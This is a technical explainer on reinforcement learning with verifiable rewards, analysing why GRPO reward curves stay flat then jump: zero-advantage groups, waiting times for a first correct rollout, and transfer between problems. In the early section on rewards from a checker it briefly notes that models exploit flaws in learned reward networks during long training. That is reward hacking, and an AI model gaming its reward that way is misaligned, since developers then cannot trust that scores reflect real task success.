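# Why Reward Jumps Suddenly in Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models: Single-Problem Learning Curves and Groups That Give No Gradient

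## Reward curves, groups of rollouts and pass rates

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, and they follow a training run on a reward curve, which plots the model's average score against the number of training steps. Some of these curves stay nearly flat for hundreds of steps and then rise suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a family of programming puzzles after warming it up with an easier reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed all their tests, and then the share climbed to nearly 100%.

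The training procedure, including the algorithm, the problems and the reward function, did not change when the climb began. Why, then, would the reward stay flat for hundreds of steps and then rise suddenly? The answer matters in practice because a developer who sees a flat curve at step 300 has to decide whether to stop the run.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a word from earlier work on small neural networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to get new examples right. The resemblance is loose, because in that earlier work the score on the training examples is high long before the jump, whereas here it stays near zero until the jump.

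### Rewards from a checker

In RLVR, the model receives a problem and writes a complete answer, called a rollout, usually with long reasoning before the final line. A checker then scores the rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two kinds of checker. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a simple rule compares it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. Both checkers score only the outcome, so a rollout with clumsy or faulty reasoning still gets the full reward if its final answer is right.

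Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, scores answers with a second neural network trained to predict which ones people prefer. DeepSeek avoided such networks for reasoning problems because models tend to find and exploit their flaws during long training runs. Checkers have since spread well beyond mathematics. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes RLVR as now a standard stage in training coding agents, the models that carry out programming jobs over many steps.

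The simplest reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and the explanation below assumes it. Real runs often add to this reward. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, and the coding-agent study gave partial credit for the fraction of checks a solution satisfied. With these additions, two wrong rollouts can earn different rewards.

### What an update does

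The training algorithms in question are policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them all to one shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes rollout $y$ given problem $x$. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make this rollout more likely. $\Psi$ is a number that measures how good the rollout was. The update makes the rollout more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If $\Psi$ is zero, the rollout has no effect.

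The model gets no correct answers from outside under this rule, so it has to produce one itself before an update can make it more likely. Ordinary supervised training instead provides the right answer for every example from the first step.

The raw reward can serve as $\Psi$, but it makes updates noisy. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the model's average reward, and call the difference the advantage. A correct rollout is then reinforced weakly on a problem the model nearly always solves and strongly on one it nearly always fails. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, estimates the baseline with an extra network that is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves memory and compute by replacing this network's estimate with the average reward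 of several rollouts sampled for the same problem.

### One GRPO training step

A step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of problems from the training set.
2. Let the current model write $G$ rollouts for each problem. These $G$ rollouts are the problem's group.
3. Run the checker on every rollout, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for each group.
4. Turn each reward into a group-relative advantage:

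$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

5. Update the parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become likelier and rollouts with negative advantages less likely. Then return to the first item with the new model and fresh rollouts.

Suppose a group has eight rollouts and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Because the algorithm normalizes rewards within each group, the advantages are the same whether a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 or −1.

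Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a dead end, training reinforces the dead end along with the useful steps. Training distinguishes the two only over many rollouts.

What the optimizer maximizes in the last item is a slightly more guarded quantity than the plain policy gradient. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, it is the average over problems of

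$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. At the start of the update the two models are identical, $\rho_i$ equals 1, and the gradient of the first term is just the advantage times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the policy gradient from before. The clipping takes away the incentive to push $\rho_i$ far from 1 in a single round.

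The last term, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so it can change the parameters even when the advantages are all zero. DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001, and *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it. From here on, "no gradient" means no gradient from the reward.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each (16 rollouts on each of 32 problems). The run lasted 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training set, so the model tried each problem about 26 times on average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a far smaller run that went through its training set 20 times with eight rollouts per visit, or 160 tries per problem. Two reward curves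 that cover the same number of steps can therefore represent very different numbers of attempts at each problem. Attempts are a more natural unit than steps for an explanation that depends on how long it takes the model to first answer a problem correctly.

### Pass rates and what an average conceals

The pass rate $p$ of a problem is the probability that one rollout of the current model solves it. Chen and colleagues write it as a sum over all the correct answers that the model could give:

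$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

So a problem can have a small pass rate because the model occasionally gives one particular correct solution, or because it can give many different correct solutions, each very rarely. The goal of RLVR is to raise the average of $p$ over all training problems.

The pass rate $p$ is not directly observable during training. With eight rollouts per problem, there are only nine possible results, from 0 to 8 correct. A problem with a pass rate of 2% will usually have 0 correct, just as a problem the model could never solve would. The difference matters because only the first problem will eventually produce a correct rollout.

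A group is mixed if it contains both correct and wrong rollouts, and unanimous (all-wrong or all-right) if all its rollouts earn the same reward. Whether a problem yields a mixed group on a given visit depends on its pass rate and on luck.

An aggregate curve plots average reward or accuracy over many problems against training steps. Training reward is the more immediate measure, but each point covers only the problems drawn at that step. Developers also plot accuracy on problems held out of training, and the two curves can diverge. In the run by Chen and colleagues, success on the training problems kept rising after the fifth epoch, from about 69% to 77%, while held-out accuracy stayed around 72%.

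Both versions average over problems, so very different changes on individual problems can produce the same curve. Suppose the mean pass rate on 100 problems rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Every problem may have risen from 0.2 to 0.6. Or the model may have reliably solved 20 problems from the start, learned 40 others completely, and never solved the other 40, in which case no problem stayed at 0.6.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, broke down an average of this kind by problem. They followed 1,495 school mathematics problems through a GRPO run and estimated each pass rate from 32 rollouts at 14 points in training. The mean pass rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798, but about half the problems ended within 0.125 of where they had started. For 53% of the problems, the pass rate reversed direction at least once, counting only changes of 0.125 or more.

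That last figure is probably due largely to chance. For a problem whose pass rate stays fixed at one half, the difference between two estimates from 32 rollouts each has a standard deviation of 0.125, so a problem that never changed could easily appear to reverse. With a threshold of 0.25, the share drops to 5%. The average change from start to finish was +0.142 and the average absolute change was 0.158, which also indicates very little net decline on individual problems. In this run, the average mostly concealed how uneven the improvement was.

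Sorting problems by difficulty first does not solve this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that problems of similar difficulty can still have very different learning dynamics. Sun and colleagues also warn that the hardest problems are few in a large mixed pool, so the easier ones dominate the average.

### The explanation as a chain of four claims

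One explanation of the flat-then-steep average reward curve starts with how the model learns single problems. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers much of this explanation in its description of hard problems that stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solved. The full explanation consists of four claims, each of which needs its own test.

1. Unanimous groups give no gradient. If all $G$ rollouts fail, or all succeed, then every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero, which is why such a group also goes by the name of zero-advantage group. The problem adds nothing to that step's update.

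2. An unsolved problem therefore waits for a first success, the first correct rollout that the model happens to sample for it during training. Until then the problem's own curve is a plateau, a long stretch in which it barely moves.

3. After the first success the pass rate rises in an S-shape, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears 1. Each correct rollout makes further correct rollouts likelier, and these feed the next updates. The whole rise of one problem from near 0 to near 1 is a flip.

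4. Many flips close together make the aggregate curve jump. Whether they do come close together depends on the difficulty mixture, meaning the distribution of pass rates over the training problems at the start. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a simplified reasoning task, ties plateaus and abrupt transitions to large gaps in the range of difficulties, and steady progress to a range without such gaps.

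The claims about single problems could all be true without explaining the jump. If 1,000 problems each flipped sharply but at times spread evenly over the run, the aggregate curve would rise gradually. All the problems also share one set of parameters, so an update computed on one can change the pass rate of another, but the explanation treats each problem as independent. This effect, called transfer, could make a problem's first success come earlier or later, and it could raise the pass rate of a problem that has so far produced only all-wrong groups.

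## Why a group that all succeeds or all fails gives no gradient

The first of the four claims follows mostly from arithmetic, which also gives the size of the update from a mixed group and the chance that a group is unanimous. The number of unanimous groups in real training depends on the model and the problems, and several research teams have counted them.

### Advantages when k of G rollouts are correct

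Suppose that rewards are 1 and 0 and that $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct. The mean reward is $k/G$. For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance equals the mean times one minus the mean, so the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

A correct rollout's reward is $1-k/G$ above the mean, and a wrong rollout's reward is $k/G$ below it. Dividing both by $\sigma$ gives the two advantages:

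$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

For a group of eight, this works out as follows.

| Correct rollouts ($k$) | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

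The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage.

When $k=0$ or $k=8$, the original formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, as *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Each advantage is then zero divided by a small positive number, which is zero.

The advantages are zero because each reward has the group's mean subtracted from it, whether or not the result is then divided by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division, therefore also gets no gradient from a group that all succeeds or all fails. The same is true of methods that compare each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts in its group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this comparison changes the mean-centred advantages only by a constant factor.

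PPO behaves differently because its baseline comes from a separate network. If that network predicts an average reward of 0.1 and all eight rollouts fail, each rollout gets an advantage of about −0.1 and the update makes all eight less likely. So eight failures do carry some information, namely which answers to avoid, and GRPO throws it away. (Sign-based advantages, which give every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1, keep it.)

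### The size of the update from a mixed group

Bay and Yearick also work out what a whole group contributes to the update. Write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the gradient of rollout $i$. The group's contribution is the average of $A_i s_i$. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the wrong ones. The $k$ correct rollouts together add $k A_{\text{correct}}\,\bar{s}_+$, and $k\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ simplifies to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. The wrong rollouts add the same amount with a minus sign. Dividing by $G$ gives

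$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The update therefore moves the model away from its wrong rollouts and towards its correct ones, with a strength equal to the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. The strength would be $\sigma^2$ if GRPO did not divide by $\sigma$.

The strength rises most with the first correct rollout. In a group of eight, it goes from 0 with no correct rollouts to 0.33 with one, and then only to 0.43, 0.48 and 0.50 with two, three and four. One success and seven failures therefore give two thirds of the maximum strength, or 44% of the maximum in Dr. GRPO, where the strength is $\sigma^2$. This is why a first success matters so much for a problem that has produced only all-wrong groups.

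Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as exactly the size of the update. This is true in their simplest case, a model with one parameter per problem, because $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ always equals 1 there. In a language model, the size also depends on how much the two average gradients differ, which varies by problem.

The identity also describes only the first update on a fresh batch of rollouts. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, and after the first, the probability ratios $\rho_i$ move away from 1 and clipping can take effect. A unanimous group still gives no gradient in these later updates, because the ratios multiply an advantage of zero.

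### How often a group is unanimous

The rollouts in a group are independent samples from the same model. All $G$ of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate ($p$) | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
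| 0.2 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.95 produces groups that all succeed or all fail as often as one with a pass rate of 0.05. At 0.95, nearly all of those groups contain only correct answers.

With eight rollouts, a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 gives no gradient on about two visits out of three. Larger groups solve this for problems the model can sometimes do. They help little at a pass rate of 0.001, where even 64 rollouts usually all fail, and they cannot help at exactly 0 or 1.

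### Why the average pass rate misleads

Putting a dataset's average pass rate into this formula can greatly underestimate the share of unanimous groups when pass rates vary between problems. Suppose the average is 0.5 and groups have eight rollouts. If every problem has a pass rate of 0.5, then 0.8% of groups are unanimous. If half the problems are at 0.05 and half at 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but 66% of groups are unanimous.

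The error always goes in this direction because the chance of a unanimous group, as a function of $p$, is a U-shaped curve that is lowest at 0.5 and bends upwards everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a curve over many problems is at least its value at the average pass rate. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* to prove that the real unanimous share is at least the share predicted from the average pass rate, and that the gap grows as pass rates spread out.

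On the plateau in the run by Sun and colleagues, the pass rate was below 1%. At that rate, at least 92% of groups of eight would be unanimous, however the successes were spread over the problems. The share would be higher if the successes were concentrated on a few problems.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small model on mathematics problems. The mean reward was 0.26. If every answer independently had a 26% chance of being rewarded, 9% of the groups would be unanimous, but 65% were.

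Xin notes that differences in difficulty could account for this, but that checker errors may also contribute. A checker that rejects a correct fraction because of how the model wrote it may do so in all eight rollouts, so the problem looks unsolved although the model can solve it. The formula still applies if $p$ is the probability that the checker *accepts* a rollout, but in such a case the all-wrong group reflects the checker's error more than the model's ability.

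Nie and colleagues give a more extreme example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With groups of only two, they report a pass rate of 0 for 57.5% of problems and 1 for 22.5%. If every problem had the average pass rate of 0.325, 56% of groups would be unanimous, but they calculate 90% from the individual pass rates. The 90% is probably too high. These numbers are consistent only if the remaining 20% of problems all have pass rates of almost exactly 0.5, as they would if each pass rate were estimated from two rollouts. In that case, 80% of the observed pairs were unanimous. That is still far above 56%, but many of the problems listed at 0 may have a higher true pass rate and have failed twice by chance.

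Bay and Yearick had much better estimates to work with. Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, comes with 64 rollouts by the model Llama-3.1-8B for each of 215,608 problems. They calculated the share of unanimous groups from these pass rates:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

To check the result without the formula, they drew groups directly from the recorded rollouts and got 43% at size 8 and 30% at size 16.

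Going from 8 to 64 rollouts requires eight times as much sampling and still leaves 17% of groups without a gradient. Bay and Yearick regard 11.2% as a floor that no group size can lower, because the model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its 64 attempts and 7.2% in all of them. The true floor is probably lower. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts more often than not, so some of the 4.0% are likely solvable.

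### Measured shares in training runs

The share of unanimous groups can rise or fall during training, because all-wrong groups become rarer as the model starts to solve hard problems, while all-right groups become more common as it masters easy ones.

In *DAPO*, the number of problems with only correct rollouts kept growing over the run, so fewer problems in each batch produced a gradient and the update became noisier. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same change in terms of advantages, which cluster near zero as most groups become almost always correct. The few remaining wrong rollouts get increasingly large negative advantages. In the paper's formula, the size of these advantages has no limit, but in a real group of $G$ rollouts the most negative value is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or −2.65 for eight rollouts, which occurs when a single one is wrong.

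Yu and colleagues logged a standard GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems. Of the 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced groups that all succeeded or all failed. The share was 53.6% early in the run, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

The share of groups that give no gradient can be higher still in tool-calling, where the model learns to call outside programs with the right arguments. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that only around 20% of problems gave a mixed group of eight, in two training set-ups with two different models. They saw about the same share in the first 20 steps with larger models. They had already filtered the training data. For one set-up they removed problems that a partly trained model got right twice or wrong twice, and for the other, problems that a stronger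 model failed eight times.

If all of a problem's rollouts were correct in one pass through the data, the chance that they would all be correct again in the next pass was, for most of training, above 80% in one set-up and above 90% in the other. This suggests that most of these all-correct groups were not lucky streaks on problems of medium difficulty.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of multi-step household tasks, the total share of unanimous groups drifted slowly downward instead. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, attribute the drift to all-wrong groups becoming mixed. The share averaged about 42% but varied between 10% and 90% across training iterations. Most of that variation is probably noise, because each iteration had only ten groups. With a true share of 42%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

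Before training, Zhai and Wang had also collected one group for each of 100 ALFWorld tasks. With eight rollouts per task, 25 groups were all-wrong, 61 mixed and 14 all-right. With 16 rollouts, the counts were 25, 62 and 13. If the tasks with all-wrong groups had pass rates around 0.05, doubling the group size would have turned many of those groups into mixed ones. The all-wrong count stayed at 25, so most of those tasks must have had pass rates much closer to zero. On Big-Math, by comparison, the same doubling lowers the share of groups that are all-wrong or all-right from 44% to 32%.

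These runs show that unanimous groups are common in ordinary training. However, most of the runs began with a model that could already solve a good share of its problems, and in many of their unanimous groups every answer was correct. On a plateau near zero reward, nearly all unanimous groups would be all wrong, so a run there differs from one whose model already solves most of its problems.

### Do unanimous groups slow learning?

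In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at many points in training. At each point they recorded the share of problems with only wrong rollouts, and each version's test score relative to the better of the two. The two measures had a correlation of −0.86, so the version with more all-wrong groups tended to score worse.

This is weak evidence that all-wrong groups *cause* poor performance. The all-wrong share is the average of $(1-p)^G$ over the problems in a batch. It falls whenever the model gets better at hard problems, so it is almost a measure of performance itself. Anything that made one version stronger would both lower its all-wrong share and raise its test score. The points also come from successive stages of the same runs, so they are not independent, and the reported significance (p < 0.001) overstates the evidence.

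An experiment by Nie and colleagues is more useful because it changes the share of unanimous groups directly, by changing the group size. They trained a model on GSM8K for 200 steps, using advantages centred on the group mean. With groups of four, 69% of groups in a logged run were unanimous (55% all wrong and 14% all right), and test accuracy averaged 28.4% over seven runs, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. With groups of eight, test accuracy reached 81.7%.

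That is the direction the explanation predicts, but the size of the effect is hard to account for. By the formula, going from four rollouts per group to eight can at most double the number of mixed groups, yet the gain in accuracy rose from 3 points to 56. Perhaps learning speeds up greatly once it begins, and the run with groups of four stopped too early. Doubling the group size also doubles the number of rollouts and makes each update less noisy, and the experiment does not separate these effects from that of having more mixed groups.

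*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar but less clear case, in which GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. A plausible reason is that the model already behaved well on many prompts, for example by refusing a harmful request in all eight rollouts, so every rollout got the full reward. This is a guess, because the researchers did not record how many groups were unanimous.

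Unanimous groups can also weaken the gradient from the rest of the batch, because many implementations average over all rollouts, including those with zero advantage. If 40% of rollouts have zero advantage, the average gradient is 60% of what the mixed groups alone would give. Zhai and Wang tested this by dropping groups that looked likely to become unanimous, which cut the zero-advantage share from about 40% to 28%. The gradient should grow by a factor of 1.20 (0.72/0.60), and they measured 1.16. The effect on learning is less certain, because their optimizer, AdamW, rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, which cancels part of such a change.

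A high unanimous share does not by itself mean that a run is failing. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which trained models to give shorter answers, found that the share rose above 50% about 200 steps before accuracy collapsed, but that the share stayed below 35% in stable runs. Liu and colleagues' tool-calling models, however, improved with a share of around 80%, so a threshold from one kind of training evidently does not apply to another.

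### What can still change when the advantages are zero

Zero advantage removes only the reward's part of the update. The KL penalty still contributes to the gradient for unanimous groups, though it may not make correct answers more likely. Some runs also include an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over more continuations. The bonus could bring a first success sooner by making the rollouts more varied, or delay it by making them less coherent. Liu and colleagues used neither term, so unanimous groups added nothing to the gradient in their runs.

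Partial credit is a bigger exception, because it breaks ties between wrong rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong but one earns 0.1 for correct formatting. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the formatted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if that rollout had solved the problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward difference.

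So with partial credit, an all-wrong group can produce a strong update towards something other than solving the problem. This can help if the partial reward leads towards correct answers, as the fraction of tests passed might, but it can also do harm. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* traces collapses in its training partly to all-wrong groups with nearly equal rewards, where dividing by a tiny standard deviation turned small differences into large advantages.

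Finally, training on other problems can raise or lower a problem's pass rate even when its own groups give no gradient. For example, a model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may start to solve a harder one that it has always failed.

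## How long a problem waits for its first success

If every answer sampled for a problem so far has been wrong, the time until the first correct one depends on the problem's pass rate, the group size and how often the run samples the problem. For many hard problems, that time is longer than the whole run.

### The wait at a fixed pass rate

One visit to a problem produces at least one correct rollout with probability

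$$q = 1-(1-p)^G$$

While every rollout fails, the problem's own groups leave $p$ unchanged. If updates from other problems leave it unchanged too, every visit has the same chance $q$, and the number of visits up to the first success, $N$, has a geometric distribution:

$$P(N=n) = (1-q)^{n-1}\,q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{q}$$

When successes are rare, $q$ is close to $Gp$ (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, 2026), so a pass rate ten times lower means a wait about ten times longer.

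| Pass rate ($p$) | Mean visits, $G=8$ | Mean visits, $G=16$ | Mean visits, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 125 | 63 | 16 |
| 0.0001 | 1,250 | 625 | 157 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a group of eight contains a success 0.8% of the time, so the first success takes 125 visits on average. Half of such problems get their first success within 87 visits, but 5% still have none after 374.

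Groups of 64 cut the average to 16 visits, but both group sizes need about 1,000 rollouts, because the chance of at least one success depends only on the total number of attempts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same fact to compare ways of using a fixed number of rollouts.

### Why luck alone is usually too slow

Training usually visits each problem once per pass through the dataset. The run by Chen and colleagues made 20 passes in 140 steps, so 125 passes would have taken almost 900 steps. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, trained for much longer relative to the size of their dataset. They ran 1,200 steps with 128 of their 2,000 problems in each, which comes to about 77 visits per problem, or 614 rollouts at eight per visit.

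The next table gives the chance of at least one success on a problem after 26 attempts (as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero), 160 attempts (as in Chen and colleagues' run), and 614 attempts.

| Pass rate ($p$) | 26 attempts | 160 attempts | 614 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 2.6% | 15% | 46% |
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6% |

So if most problems with a pass rate of 0.001 or below become solved in a run of ordinary length, chance successes at that pass rate cannot be the main reason. Their pass rates must have risen first, and under GRPO the main remaining explanation is transfer from other problems.

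Zhu and Han's experiment gives direct evidence of such transfer. They took the 147 training problems that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed in all 64 attempts, then ran ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. The share of the 147 that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.2% to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and then stayed there. They conclude that GRPO excludes most such problems from learning.

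A separate test set included 22 problems that the model had also failed 64 times. The model never trained on these, so it could not have learned from a first success on any of them. Their average pass rate still rose from 0.6% to 23.9%. The problems in the training set apparently did no better, since the model solved only about 24% of them even with eight attempts each. The comparison is rough because there were only 22 test problems (five of them reaching a 100% pass rate would account for nearly all of the rise), but it suggests that training on a particular problem did little to help the model solve it.

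Chen and colleagues saw the same thing with a stricter test. During training, some problems in their evaluation sets went from no success in 256 samples to at least one, though again the model did not train on those problems.

Training on easy problems can raise a model's score on hard ones without teaching it new mathematics. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the untrained model's scores rose on every benchmark, so some of its answers had been marked wrong only because of how it presented them. A model that learns on easy problems where to put its answer will also get more hard problems right.

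The size of the effect on one problem follows from the gradient of its pass rate. If an update moves the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, then to first order

$$\Delta p = \nabla_\theta p \cdot \Delta\theta = p\;\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,y \text{ correct}\big]\cdot \Delta\theta$$

The factor $p$ in front means that, for a given alignment between the two vectors, transfer multiplies the pass rate instead of adding a fixed amount. The product can also be zero or negative. Zhu and Han make this point about training on a problem with hints, which may not help the model solve it without them.

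A problem's first success can come much sooner if its pass rate grows by a constant factor. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.0001 and transfer raises it by 10% with each pass through the data. With groups of eight attempts, the chance of a first success within 48 passes is 54%, compared with 4% if the rate stayed fixed. After 48 passes, the growing rate is just under 0.01, nearly a hundred times its starting value, but it would still look like zero on a reward curve.

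In all these experiments, problems labeled "unsolvable" may still have pass rates above zero. A model that solves a problem 4.6% of the time has a 5% chance of failing it 64 times in a row. Sun and colleagues recorded 128 failures on some of their puzzle families, and a model with a pass rate of 2.3% would have the same 5% chance of failing that many times in a row.

### Measuring the time to a first success

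The study of the "zero-to-one jump" by Zhu and colleagues measured first successes directly. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and trained it on the same 1,024 problems for ten consecutive steps, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. Because every problem came up at every step, they could follow each one without gaps. They define a problem's time to first positive as

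$$\mathrm{TTFP}(x) = \min\{t : \text{at least one rollout for } x \text{ is correct at step } t\}$$

and set it to infinity if no rollout succeeds within the period they observe. A problem makes a negative-to-positive transition when it has no correct rollout at one evaluation and at least one at the next.

Such transitions were most frequent at step 1. Zhu and colleagues resumed training twice from the model at that step, with the same optimizer state, data order and settings, so that only the random sampling of rollouts differed. They evaluated both replays with 64 rollouts per problem and averaged the results over three runs.

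They then looked for a feature of the failed rollouts that distinguished problems about to get a first success from the rest. They used entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its exponential, $\rho_t$, is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at position $t$. For each rollout, they divided the average of $\rho_t$ over the first 20% of tokens by its average over the whole rollout. This ratio tended to be higher on problems that later got a success. Further into the answer, entropy was similar for both kinds of problem.

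Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis on programming problems, training a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for five steps on 512 problems. They compared 83 cases where an unsolved problem got a success at the next step with 550 where it did not. When one case is drawn at random from each set, the one about to succeed has the higher early entropy 61% of the time (95% interval 53% to 68%), compared with 50% by chance. They tried three definitions of "early" on these same cases and reported the one that best separated the two sets, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

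The signal may also just reflect difficulty. A problem with a 5% pass rate is much more likely to be solved at the next step than one with a 0.01% pass rate, and its failed rollouts may also differ. If so, early entropy would help identify the easier problems without showing that any of them was getting closer to a solution. Zhu and colleagues built a training method, NAPO, on the signal.

### First successes that do not last

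The counts from the two replays are less encouraging than the phrase "zero-to-one jump" suggests. A problem counts as solved here if at least one of 64 rollouts is correct.

| Training problems | Unsolved to solved | Solved to unsolved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replay ("good") | 120 | 116 | 4 |
| Second replay ("bad") | 118 | 103 | 15 |

Nearly as many problems lost their successes as gained them. The study calls the first replay good because it had more gains and slightly earlier ones (an average time to first positive of 1.213 steps against 1.225). Both differences are tiny, and the second, "bad" replay had the larger net gain on the training problems. The first replay did better on the three validation sets. On the largest set, it solved 12 of 134 previously unsolved problems, while the second replay solved about 8. In each replay, about 5 solved problems became unsolved.

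Chance alone produces transitions like these in both directions. A problem whose pass rate stays at 1% gets at least one success in 64 attempts 47% of the time. Two evaluations of the same unchanged model would therefore differ half the time on whether the problem was ever solved, equally often in each direction. If all the transitions were due to chance, the net gain would have a standard deviation of about 15 for one run, or about 9 for an average over three independent runs. A net gain of 4 is well within that range, and 15 is not far outside it.

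The programming experiment has the same pattern. At the first four of its five steps, the number of problems without a correct rollout was 153, 155, 162 and 163. Over that time 58 problems switched from unsolved to solved, but the number unsolved still rose by 10, so there must have been 68 switches from solved to unsolved.

Chen and colleagues provide a test for telling a real first success from an accident. Suppose a problem had no correct answer in 256 samples before training and has $c$ correct answers in 256 samples afterwards. If the pass rate has not changed, each success is equally likely to fall in either set of samples, and the chance that all $c$ fall in the later one is

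$$P_{\text{chance}}(c) = \binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

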